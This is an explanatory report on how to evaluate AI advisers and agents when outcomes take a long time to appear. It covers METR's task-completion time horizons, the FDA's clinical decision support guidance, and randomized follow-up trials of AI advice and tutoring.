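# Evaluating AI advice and AI agents over short and long time horizons

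## What "time horizon" means and why late outcomes are hard to evaluate

An AI adviser is a language model that answers a person's question and leaves any action to that person. An AI agent is a language model inside a program that lets it take many actions in a row, such as running code or sending messages. People who rely on either want to know beforehand whether its work is good, which is hard to judge when the results take a long time to appear. Advice may prove right or wrong within a day or only after a whole career, and an agent may work for a minute or a whole weekend before anyone checks the result. Researchers, companies and regulators use the phrase "time horizon" in all these cases, although it can mean at least four different lengths of time.

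### Four lengths of time

Outcome lag is the time between an answer and when somebody can observe its result. The decision window is the time a person has to review advice before they must act on it. Run length is the number of steps or hours an agent works without a human turn. The planning horizon is how far into the future a system's objective takes results into account.

Suppose a 35-year-old man brings four questions to the same adviser, which can also work as an agent when a question calls for research. The durations below are rough illustrations.

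| Question | Outcome lag | Decision window | Run length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do I call an ambulance for this chest pain? | Hours to days | Minutes | One reply, a few seconds |
| How do I prepare for tomorrow's interview? | A week or two | One evening | Two hours of research on the employer |
| Do I accept this mortgage offer, which lapses tomorrow? | Ten years or more | One day | One reply, a few seconds |
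| How much do I pay into my pension? | Thirty years | Months | A day of comparing funds |

He has about the same amount of time to think about the interview and the mortgage, but he learns how the interview went within two weeks and how the mortgage went after ten years. The mortgage and the pension both have a very long outcome lag, but only the pension gives him time to ask a second adviser. Run length, the time the agent spends working, doesn't depend on either the time he has to decide or the outcome lag. The agent could spend a day researching lenders or ten seconds answering his pension question without changing when he learns how either decision turned out.

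Planning horizon has no column because it is set by the system's designer rather than by the question. In reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for results, designers usually set it with a discount factor, written γ. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard form: the system maximises the expected sum of its rewards, with a reward t steps ahead weighted by γ^t, where γ is at least 0 and below 1. If one step is a year, a reward thirty years away keeps 74% of its weight at γ = 0.99 and about 4% at γ = 0.9. A company can also train an adviser on immediate ratings, which judge an answer before its outcome is known. That adviser's planning horizon ends with the conversation, even if the conversation is about a pension. A model that works from written instructions alone has no γ for an outsider to check, so its planning horizon is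 hard to establish.

A run can be long because the task is long or because the agent is inefficient. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by defining a task's intrinsic horizon as the smallest number of effective actions an ideal agent would need. By its count, finding and buying wireless headphones for under $200 takes eight. If an agent spends fifty actions on a simple task because it keeps failing at one part, the task's intrinsic horizon is still short. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on long-running agents, also ties "horizon" to the steps a task requires. It distinguishes horizon from how much text a model can take in at once and from whether the system keeps information between sessions. A system that can take in a great deal of text may still keep nothing from one session to the next.

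### What METR's time horizon measures

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, publishes the best-known "time horizon". *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% task-completion time horizon, which is how long humans typically take to do tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. It measures a task's difficulty by how long skilled humans need to do it, which makes it different from all four of the time horizons above.

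METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures a time horizon. For most tasks, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning or cybersecurity to attempt the task, and takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts. It then runs the AI agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, in which the probability of success falls from near 1 on short tasks towards 0 on long ones. The curve is P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log t)), where t is the human time, and the 50% horizon is the value of t at which a = b·log t. Success rates can still vary widely between tasks of about that length. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

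METR warns against reading the time horizon as the length of time an agent can act alone. Agents typically work several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so their runs are well below the time horizon in length. For evaluating advice, it matters more that METR designed the tasks behind these measurements to be self-contained, with success criteria that a program can check. Their outcome lag is therefore close to zero, however long they take a human. A model may complete a programming task that would take a person sixteen hours and be scored soon after it stops. A high score on such tasks is not evidence about how good a model's advice is when the result arrives in 2050.

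Human time is also an imperfect scale for difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for AI rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes and rose almost linearly with the logarithm elsewhere. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in October the company's agents had a success rate of 46% on its own research tasks that take humans two to four hours and 35% on those that take four to eight. The rate also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

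Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update also added more open-ended tasks, and models remain weaker at work that calls for judgement than at coding.

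### Judging the result and judging the work

Outcome evaluation examines what happened, such as whether the patient was having a heart attack or whether the code passed its tests. Process evaluation examines the steps and reasons behind an answer. It would check whether the adviser asked the chest pain patient about breathlessness and earlier heart trouble. For the pension, it would check whether the adviser asked about existing savings, counted the fees and got the compound interest right. Qi and colleagues list success and catastrophic risk among the outcome metrics for agents. Their process metrics include how often an agent breaks its constraints and how complete a record it leaves.

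Outcome evaluation and process evaluation can conflict in either direction. An adviser that tells every caller with chest pain to go to bed will be right about most of them, because most chest pain is not a heart attack, and an outcome evaluation on twenty callers could easily miss the fault. Sound pension advice can end badly if markets fall in the year the client retires. Process evaluation is less exposed to luck, and an evaluator can do it on the day the advice is given. But it needs a standard for good steps, and that standard can be wrong.

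Chen and colleagues found that in both training and evaluating agents, a single reward or pass/fail check becomes less informative as the number of steps grows, and researchers respond by scoring individual steps. A single fail verdict on a 500-step run, for example, doesn't show which step went wrong. They also warn that if developers train an agent on one idea of what counts as progress and evaluators grade it on the same idea, the grades won't reveal any mistake in that idea. They are concerned with long tasks, but the problem is worse for late outcomes, because a long coding task ends in a test that can expose the mistake, while a pension adviser graded on its reasoning may face no such test for decades.

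When there is no quick test, evaluators can use expert ratings, as METR did with its newer tasks. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and had its own researchers score the designs. Newsroom America, summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that the staff considered none of them useful. The same article says the newest models, such as Opus 5.5, were "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. These statements seem inconsistent, possibly because of where the raters set the bar. Expert ratings are weaker evidence because they depend on that choice, but for many open-ended tasks they are the only evidence available immediately.

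Evaluation is also only one of three jobs, alongside monitoring and oversight. Evaluation measures how well a system does on a set of cases, usually before release or when a new version appears. Monitoring tracks a system in use and raises an alarm. Oversight lets people approve an action, stop it or take over. Qi and colleagues separate the corresponding parts of an agent: anomaly monitors and constraint checkers that operate during the run, logs for later analysis, and a channel through which a human receives alerts and gives approval. Each job is limited by a different length of time. A long outcome lag leaves few results for evaluation. A long run means there is more to monitor and more time for a mistake to spread before a person looks. A short decision window leaves people little time for oversight, and a US rule on medical software is accordingly stricter for urgent advice than for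 long-term advice.

### Why a long outcome lag makes evaluation hard

When outcomes take a long time to appear, few results are available while a model is still in use. If a model is in service for a time T and the outcome lag is L, only its answers from the first T − L have produced results by the time it is retired, and none have if L is longer than T. For example, a model that gives mortgage advice for one year, with an outcome lag of ten years, is retired before any case is complete. Cases that finish early are also unrepresentative. A borrower who loses the house in the second year appears in the data long before one who repays over twenty-five years, so early results make the advice look worse than it is. Early results can also make speculative investment advice look better than it is, because gains may appear before a crash.

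The longer an outcome takes to appear, the more other causes can affect it. The size of a pension depends on wages, illness, divorce, tax law and the stock market as well as on what an adviser recommended when the saver was 35. To isolate the effect of the advice, an evaluator needs a comparison group that did not receive it and has to track both groups until the outcome is known.

People also follow advice only in part. The man may pay in half of what the adviser suggested and stop for three years when a child arrives. If half the users follow the advice fully and the others ignore it, the average difference between users and the comparison group is half what it would be if everyone followed it. The sample needed to detect a difference grows with the inverse square of that difference, so the evaluator needs about four times as many people. Counting only the users who followed the advice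 would not solve this problem, because people who save steadily for thirty years tend to have had steady jobs and would probably have done better than average with any adviser.

Late outcomes are also hard to evaluate because new models quickly replace old ones. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led the Capabilities Index, which the research organisation Epoch AI produces by combining many benchmarks into one score. By November, the two leaders were Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*). METR's update log shows similar turnover over a longer period, with five OpenAI models added between August 2025 and April 2026 (GPT-5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4). A model can stay in use after it loses the lead, but many become unavailable. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, it re-estimated only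 14 of the 33 models it had measured before, in part because some were no longer publicly available. METR needs at least one to two weeks per model, even for tasks that a program can score. That delay is tolerable for a model that leads for two months, but a ten-year lag is sixty times as long as the model's lead.

A result that arrives after a model is no longer in use can still show whether a particular piece of advice was sound, and testers can then check whether the current model gives the same advice. But it doesn't measure how often the current model goes wrong on the questions people now ask. The delay also hampers training. Reinforcement learning has driven the gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the answer, but it is harder to apply where success is slow to confirm, as Newsroom America notes.

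### How many outcomes are enough

Suppose an evaluator wants to show that an adviser's answers cause serious harm in fewer than 1% of cases, and has seen no harm so far. If the true rate of harm is p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no harm in n cases is (1 − p)^n. At p = 1%, that chance falls to 5% when n reaches 299, so after about 300 harmless outcomes the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. The rule of three approximates this upper limit as 3/n when none of the n cases shows harm. If one of the 300 cases is harmful, the limit rises to about 1.6%.

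A busy service could collect 300 outcomes for chest pain in weeks, and whether one caller is having a heart attack has almost no bearing on whether the next one is. If advice takes ten years to show results, an evaluator who asks the adviser on behalf of 300 people at once must still wait ten years for the outcomes.

The 300 outcomes would also provide less information than 300 independent ones. The people live through the same decade, with the same interest rates, recessions and housing market, so their outcomes tend to go well or badly together. If ρ is the correlation between any two outcomes, the effective sample size, meaning the number of independent cases that would estimate the average as precisely, is n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ). With n = 300 and ρ = 0.1, this gives 300 / (1 + 299 × 0.1), or about 10. Ten harmless outcomes put the rate of harm below roughly 26%, a bound too high to be reassuring.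 The conversion is approximate, since the formula concerns the precision of an average and the rule of three concerns a run of cases without harm, but the order of magnitude is accurate enough for planning a test.

The value of 0.1 is an assumption, and with a correlation of 0.01 the same 300 people would count as about 75. At 0.1, adding more people helps very little because the effective sample can never exceed 1/ρ, which is 10. Three thousand users and three million users both count as just under 10. To collect the equivalent of 300 independent outcomes, the evaluator would need about thirty economies that do not rise and fall together, or about thirty separate decades.

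## A US medical software rule that is stricter for urgent advice than for long-term advice

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including some software that advises doctors. Clinical decision support software helps clinicians choose tests, diagnoses and treatments. The FDA's guidance on this software can treat the same kind of prediction differently depending on how urgent it is. The current version, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dates from 29 January and replaced one from 6 January.

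### What the rule covers

In December 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act took some software out of the legal definition of a medical device. Decision support software falls outside the definition only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart trace or continuous glucose readings.
2. It uses medical information of the kind that clinicians use in caring for a patient, such as symptoms, single test results and published guidelines.
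3. It gives recommendations to a health care professional without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

Software outside the definition does not have to meet the FDA's requirements for devices before or after it goes on sale, as Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains. Software inside the definition may need FDA clearance or approval before it goes on sale, although some devices are exempt.

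Software that gives a single answer, such as one risk score or one treatment, fails the third criterion and is legally a device. But the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one answer is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other three criteria.

At a town hall on 11 March, transcribed in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official said that software built on a language model may also meet the fourth criterion if it gives the clinician enough information to review the basis for its advice.

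The guidance describes how the FDA currently interprets the statute. It does not bind developers or the agency, so a developer can take a different approach that satisfies the statute.

### Three pairs of examples

The FDA illustrates its policy with pairs of similar programs. Three of these pairs differ in their time frame.

| The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | The FDA does intend to enforce them | What else differs |
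|---|---|---|
| Risk of future cardiovascular events, from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Risk of a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours | Nothing stated |
| Risk of death or complications 90 days and one year after a lung transplant, for planning before the operation | Risk of death during surgery or the hospital stay, to guide immediate escalation of care | The urgent version uses near real-time body measurements |
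| Choice of care for chronic low back pain | Choice of care for acute back pain from trauma or another emergency | The cause of the pain and the treatment it may need |

The cardiovascular pair is the clearest comparison, because the FDA describes the two programs as having the same functionality apart from the 24-hour time frame. When someone asked about this example at the town hall, the FDA official answered that the clinician would not have enough time to consider the basis of the recommendation. He added that software predicting harm within 24 hours does not necessarily fail the fourth criterion, so 24 hours is not a cut-off.

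The transplant pair is harder to interpret. In their town hall slides, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, Faruq and Deoras (2026) attribute the urgent program's failure to the fourth criterion alone. But the program also relies on near real-time measurements, and the FDA counts repeated measurements of a signal as a pattern, which can make software a device however much time the clinician has. A developer can't tell from this pair whether a slower program with the same inputs would escape enforcement.

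The back pain programs recommend care rather than predict anything over a stated period, and they differ in how soon the patient may need that care. A patient with a spinal injury may need surgery today, whereas someone who has had back pain for two years can wait while a doctor reads the reasons for the software's recommendation.

### Why the FDA treats urgent advice differently

The FDA gives two reasons. A clinician facing an urgent decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation, so the software cannot meet the fourth criterion. Urgency also increases automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions. A clinician may follow wrong advice or fail to act because the software gave no prompt. The agency's only cited source for the claim that urgency increases this bias is a 2004 conference paper by M. L. Cummings.

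There is good evidence that people check less well when they have less time. In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, participants answered clinical questions first unaided and then with a search engine for medical literature. With the search engine, the group under high time pressure got 41% right and the group under low time pressure got 65% right. Their unaided scores were much closer, at 31% and 36%. The experiment had no automated adviser, so it is evidence about the time needed for review, not about automation bias.

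The evidence on automation bias itself is mixed. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI system's estimates in view. Both times, they had a time limit on half the images. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true percentage, a threshold used for one type of DNA test. In about 7% of the AI-assisted estimates, an expert who had been correct alone gave an incorrect estimate when shown an incorrect one from the AI. These reversals were no more frequent under time pressure, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth.

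The researchers also measured how much the AI's estimate influenced the experts' final estimates. Their model starts from a weighted average, F = (1 − w)I + wA, where I is the expert's own initial estimate, A is the AI's, F is the final estimate and w is the weight on the AI's estimate. If w were 0.5, an expert who first estimated 20% and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would arrive at 30%, crossing the 25% threshold. In the fitted model, the AI's estimate had nearly as much influence as the expert's own, and its influence grew under time pressure.

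The 7% may overstate the AI's effect, because some experts would probably have crossed the threshold on a second attempt without AI, and no group repeated the task that way. The AI also improved the experts' accuracy overall and reduced how much time pressure lowered it.

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, tested 129 members of the public. Participants saw two faces for 2, 5 or 10 seconds and decided whether they belonged to the same person. They then saw the answer of a simulated recognition system that was right 92.3% of the time, and could change their decision. They changed it on 17.7% of trials at 2 seconds and 14.8% at 10 seconds. Part of this difference arose because their first answers were worse at 2 seconds, so they had more reason to change them after seeing the system's answer.

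Time pressure did not significantly increase the number of system errors that participants accepted. On trials where the system was wrong, its advice cut their accuracy by 44% with a 2-second limit and 31% with a 10-second limit, relative to their unaided answers. But each condition had only two such trials, too few to rule out a real difference. The limit also applied only to viewing the faces, and participants could take as long as they liked to answer. A doctor in an emergency often has plenty of information on the screen but no time to think about it.

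*Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* found no greater dependence on automation under time pressure, unlike several earlier studies, which had put participants under much stronger time pressure. The luggage system was also right only 85% of the time, and participants were more accurate without it, so they had good reason not to depend on it.

These studies support the FDA's first reason better than its second. Having less time to decide makes advice harder to check. It also seems to make people rely more on the software in some tasks, but it is still unclear whether it makes them accept more of the software's mistakes.

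### The case for checking urgent advice beforehand

Someone can catch an error in medical software before release, when a clinician reads the advice, or after the outcome is known. A clinician who has two minutes can't check the advice well, and an error found after the outcome is found too late for that patient. The developer or the regulator therefore has to find more of the errors before release. This reason for the FDA's policy holds even if automation bias doesn't increase under pressure.

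The main objection is that software may help most in urgent cases. In the face-matching experiment, the system improved accuracy most at 2 seconds. Rules that delay a good sepsis alarm could cause deaths, and regulators should weigh that risk when deciding how much evidence to require. However, people who rely more on software when they are short of time are also more exposed to its errors, so it is more important to know its error rate in advance.

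A longer review may not give much protection either. Even when given 10 seconds, Hua and colleagues' participants reached only 80% accuracy with the system's help, well below the 92.3% it achieved alone, because they overruled many of its correct answers and accepted some of its wrong ones. They were untrained, and trained clinicians who are given an explanation may do better. But the FDA's fourth criterion only requires that clinicians be able to review the advice, without requiring evidence that they catch its errors.

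### What changed between 2022 and 2026

The FDA's previous guidance, issued in September 2022 and reproduced in Innolitics' *FDA Guidance Clinical Decision Support Software*, was stricter about long-term predictions. Software for time-critical decisions failed the third and fourth criteria, but any risk score for a specific disease also failed the third, whatever period it covered. A ten-year cardiovascular risk score and a 24-hour one were therefore both devices, and the guidance made no enforcement exception for single answers.

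In January 2026 the FDA introduced that exception and removed urgency from the third criterion, leaving it as a consideration under the fourth. The time frame now matters more because the agency relaxed oversight of slower predictions but not of urgent ones. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) nevertheless concludes that the revision is not a fundamental deregulatory shift, since many existing policies remain. The agency did not seek public comment on the changes, which *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls unusual for revisions of this size.

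The 6 January version still contained a reference to time-critical decisions under the third criterion, which a National Law Review commentary described as a possible oversight. The FDA deleted the reference on 29 January.

Moving urgency to the fourth criterion also makes the policy easier to defend legally. BioWorld's *Thompson rips FDA guidance for CDS software* reports regulatory attorney Brad Thompson's 2022 objection that Congress had never mentioned time-critical decisions. The statute still doesn't mention them, but it requires that a clinician be able to review the basis for a recommendation, and one can reasonably argue that this review takes time.

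The FDA has still not said how many minutes or hours make a decision time-critical. National Law Review's *FDA Issues Final Guidance Clinical Decision Support Technology Implications Software* noted that the 2022 version lacked a definition, and the 2026 version doesn't supply one. One example in the 2026 version is software that uses daily heart rate, blood pressure and similar readings to predict whether a heart failure patient will need to go to hospital. The FDA classes this as time-critical without saying whether the prediction covers the next day or the next month. A fixed limit would be easier to apply but would work poorly, because the time a clinician needs depends on how much there is to review. Without one, developers may have to ask the agency about individual products.

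Urgency matters less for software that advises patients directly. The exclusion covers only software that advises health care professionals, so software meant to support patients or caregivers is a device whether its advice concerns chest pain tonight or heart disease in twenty years. Under other policies, the FDA may still choose not to enforce the requirements for some of this software.

### Time to review advice is not time to see whether it was right

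The FDA's distinction depends on how long the clinician has to decide, not on how long the outcome takes to appear. The two often go together in medicine, but not always. The agency's examples of software that can fall outside the device definition include a program that reads a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry results and suggests options for intravenous fluids. The effects of the fluids may show within a day, but the clinician has time to consider the options first.

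Time to review a long-term prediction helps a doctor catch only some errors. A doctor with a week to consider a ten-year cardiovascular risk score can notice that the software has the wrong blood pressure, or that its developers tested it on much older patients, but cannot tell by looking at the patient that the score is twice as high as it should be.

Suppose the software gives 1,000 patients a ten-year risk of 10% each, when their true risk is 5%. If events occur evenly over time, the software's figure implies about 10 events in the first year and the true figure about 5. Even if the software were right, there would be about a 7% chance of seeing five or fewer, so the first year's count would not be enough to establish the error. If the software made the same mistake about the next 24 hours, the hospital would see about 50 events instead of the predicted 100 within a day of the last prediction.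 Treatment makes the long-term error still harder to detect, because a patient who starts taking a drug in response to the score may avoid a heart attack.

The FDA does ask for some protection against this. It recommends that developers who want to meet the fourth criterion describe their data and the results of their validation studies, so that clinicians can judge whether the software suits their patients. It applies this to non-urgent decisions too. One example is software, trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, that suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. The FDA classes it as a device because clinicians can't see which inputs it considered, which variables drove its recommendations or whether the validation data were independent of the development data.

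Disclosure lets a clinician judge the evidence, but that evidence may be out of date. To validate a ten-year prediction against real outcomes, a developer needs patients whose risk factors were recorded at least ten years ago, and smoking rates and treatments may have changed since then. Under the 2026 policy, the FDA may leave the software unreviewed, so that individual doctors have to judge whether the old results still apply. By contrast, some proposals for AI agents would impose stricter limits on systems that plan further ahead. For a ten-year risk score, a more direct remedy would be to require the developer to keep comparing predictions with outcomes after release, starting with events in the first few years.

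## Trials that measured people again weeks after the AI's help

Many effects of advice appear within weeks, whereas a ten-year risk score takes ten years to check. To measure these earlier effects, researchers can randomly choose who gets an AI's help, then question everyone again later. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran such a trial in July 2025.

### A trial of advice on health, careers and relationships

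*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) tested 2,302 adults who broadly matched the UK population. Each participant chose one topic, either health, careers or relationships, and answered 16 questions about it. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to one of nine groups for a 20-minute conversation with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

Eight of the groups discussed their chosen topic and received advice. Each had a different combination of three settings: whether the model's instructions stressed safety, whether they asked for specific, actionable advice, and whether the model had the participant's personal details and questionnaire answers. The ninth group, the control, talked to the same model about hobbies. A friendly chat can lift someone's mood whatever the topic, so this control helped separate that lift from the effect of the advice.

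Participants filled in questionnaires on mood, sleep, physical symptoms and social life before the conversation, immediately after it, and again two to three weeks later. The researchers combined the answers into one well-being score. In essence, they estimated the effect of advice at time t as

effect(t) = (A_t − A_0) − (C_t − C_0)

where A is the average score of the people who received advice, C is the average score of the control group, and time 0 is before the conversation. Subtracting the control group's change removes anything that affected both groups, such as good weather in late July.

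Immediately after the conversation, the effect was −0.09 (95% interval −0.15 to −0.03). At the follow-up, it was −0.02 (−0.07 to 0.04). Luettgau and colleagues suggest that the hobby conversations gave people a temporary lift, which would produce the early gap even if talking about problems didn't make people feel worse than before. By the follow-up, well-being was roughly back to its starting level in both groups. Advice was therefore no better than a chat about hobbies, but the trial had no group without a conversation, so it can't show whether either was better than nothing.

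At the follow-up, 75.6% of those who had received personal advice said they had followed it, compared with 59.5% of the control group, who had mostly received suggestions about their hobbies. The lack of benefit was therefore not because people ignored the advice. If advice affects only the people who follow it, the largest benefit for them consistent with the interval is about 0.04 / 0.756, or 0.05. This correction is rough because the control group also followed some suggestions, but it indicates that the advice had no large benefit even for those who followed it.

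Comparing people who followed the advice with people who didn't would have given a much more favourable answer. By the follow-up, well-being had improved by 0.11 more among people who followed the personal advice than among those who didn't. But the same gap was 0.17 in the hobby group, so people who follow advice may be the ones who would have done better anyway.

The same problem affected the ratings participants gave after seeing how things turned out. Those who had followed the advice rated its benefit about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who hadn't, and the difference was almost identical for personal advice and for hobbies. Evaluators therefore can't rely only on asking users whether advice helped them, even if they wait until the users know the result.

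The researchers also looked at whether people were more careful when more was at stake. They used a language model to grade how consequential, hard to reverse and time-consuming the main piece of advice in each conversation was. More than 60% of participants followed advice with high or very high stakes, and the researchers found no reliable decline as stakes rose. The estimated trend was slightly downward (interval −0.17 to 0.01), so a modest decline is possible. People who described their problem as very severe followed advice least often, but 62% of them still did. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that developers should build in safeguards rather than rely on users' caution. This seems right, because even if caution rises a little with the stakes, most people still act on the advice.

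### What the transcripts alone would have suggested

An evaluator who read only the transcripts would have rated GPT-4o favorably. The participant and the model kept to the assigned topic in 98.5% of conversations. The model made many usable suggestions and wrote very little that was potentially harmful.

To measure harm, the researchers had clinicians, occupational coaches and relationship counsellors grade sample advice from 0 (safe) to 4 (severely harmful). They trained a small language model on these grades and used it to check every message before the participant could read it. When it flagged a message, GPT-4o wrote a new one. After the trial, the researchers reviewed the flagged messages and judged that 0.09% of everything GPT-4o had written was potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants (just under 1%) would have read at least one such message.

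This is good evidence that obviously harmful advice was rare, but weaker evidence about borderline advice. The experts often disagreed, and their agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.35 across the topics, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers discarded the examples with the most disagreement. The filter was 96% accurate at separating safe from harmful advice, but that test left out the middle grade. The researchers reviewed only flagged messages, so the 0.09% excludes any harmful message that the filter missed.

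The advice did no more for people than a chat about hobbies, and even a perfect check of the transcripts would not have revealed this. Such a check could also have missed the benefit of giving the model personal details. Those details didn't increase the number of suggestions per conversation, but they raised the share of people who followed the advice from 73.6% to 77.7% and slightly improved well-being at the follow-up, by 0.05 (interval 0.01 to 0.08).

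A follow-up can also raise false alarms if it has no comparison group. In each group, about 6–8% of participants had noticeably worse symptoms of depression or anxiety at the follow-up than before the conversation. If AISI had followed only the people who received advice, it could have mistaken these changes for more than a hundred cases of harm. The rate was about the same among people who had talked about hobbies, so there is no sign that the advice caused the worsening.

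The trial has several limits. Participants themselves reported whether they had followed the advice, and some may have said yes to please the researchers. Each had one conversation, mostly about fairly minor problems, and the chatbot had a filter that ordinary chatbots may not have. The trial used the May 2024 version of GPT-4o, which was already fourteen months old at the time, and much stronger models have since replaced it.

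The researchers describe their follow-up results as "long-term", but three weeks is a short time in which to judge much of this advice. People could have a difficult conversation with a partner or start taking walks in that time, but they would need much longer to find out whether a change of career was wise.

Of the 2,302 participants, 112 (about 5%) did not complete the follow-up. Dropout was similar in every group, so it probably had little effect on the averages. But the trial could have missed a rare, serious harm if the people who suffered it dropped out. Follow-up trials of this size are better for measuring typical effects than for ruling out such harms.

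### Repeated advice from a personalised model

People who use a chatbot for advice often go back to it, and their reactions may change as they do. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) had 992 people discuss relationships with a language model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five consecutive days. In the memory group, the model had summaries of the participant's earlier conversations. In the survey group, it had a profile based on a questionnaire completed beforehand. In the control group, it had no personal information.

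Participants answered questions after every session. In all three groups, they increasingly saw the model as competent and useful and felt closer to it. Personalisation did not significantly affect any of these trends.

Personalisation did affect how willing people said they were to take the model's advice. After the first session, willingness was 0.34 points lower in the memory group than in the control group and 0.39 points lower in the survey group. Willingness then rose in every group, by 0.05 points more per session in the survey group than in the control group. Over four more sessions, that would reduce the survey group's gap from 0.39 to about 0.19 points. A trial that stopped after one day would have overestimated how much this kind of personalisation reduces people's willingness to take advice.

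Memory of earlier conversations can't explain the memory group's low willingness on the first day, because the model had none to remember yet. Akbulut and colleagues note that the difference may come from the model's instructions on how to personalise, which the survey group's model also had.

The apparent conflict with the AISI trial, in which personal details made people more likely to follow advice, may arise because the two teams measured different things. AISI asked people weeks later what they had done, while Google DeepMind asked them right after each conversation how they felt about the advice. The models also had different instructions, so we can't conclude from these two studies that delay alone reverses the effect.

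The study also found a possible side effect that ratings of the advice would not reveal. After five days, people in the control and memory groups were less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice than before. The survey group had no such decline. If the decline lasts, it could matter more than the quality of any single answer, because people would lose other sources of advice that might correct the chatbot's mistakes.

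The last measurements came right after the fifth session, so they don't show whether the changes last. Every group also used a chatbot and answered many of the same questions repeatedly. Without a group that only answered the questions, it is hard to tell how much of the change came from the AI. Random assignment supports the comparisons between kinds of personalisation much better than it supports the claim that repeated exposure to AI caused the trends all groups shared.

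Some benefits take weeks to appear. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave some of 486 US students Flourish, a well-being app that combines a chatbot with exercises such as keeping a journal, and put the others on a waiting list. Students answered surveys at the start and after two, four and six weeks. Those with the app reported more positive emotions than the others at week four (by 0.23 standard deviations) and week six (by 0.33), but not at week two. The app had no significant effect on depression, anxiety or stress.

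A two-week trial would have missed the improvement in mood. But comparing the app with a waiting list weakens the evidence that it helped. Students on a waiting list know they are getting nothing, and the others may have felt better just because somebody was offering them support. AISI used a tougher comparison, conversations about hobbies. Two of the researchers on the student trial work for the company that makes the app, and another holds shares in it. The students also still had the app at week six, so the trial didn't measure what happens when they stop using it.

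### A maths tutor that raised practice scores but not exam scores

Help can improve someone's work while leaving them less able to do it alone. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues tested this with nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey (*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, 2024). Their earlier draft, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, describes the experiment in detail.

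The trial ran in autumn 2023 in about fifty classes, with four 90-minute sessions that covered around 15% of the term's mathematics. In each session, a teacher first reviewed a topic. Students then practised on a set of problems and finally sat an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem tested the same idea as one of the practice problems, and both parts counted towards students' grades.

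The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three kinds of practice. The control classes had their textbooks and notes. Others also had GPT Base, a chatbot much like ChatGPT that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The remaining classes had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with two safeguards. Teachers supplied it with the correct solutions and common student mistakes, and it was instructed to give hints without revealing the answer.

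| Help during practice | Practice score, with help | Exam score, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes only | 28% | 32% |
| GPT Base | 42% | 27% |
| GPT Tutor | 65% | 32% |

The scores for the two chatbots are the control average plus each chatbot's estimated effect. Relative to the control classes, GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% and made no significant difference to exam scores. GPT Tutor's safeguards appear to have prevented a drop in exam scores, but the improvement in practice did not carry over to the exam.

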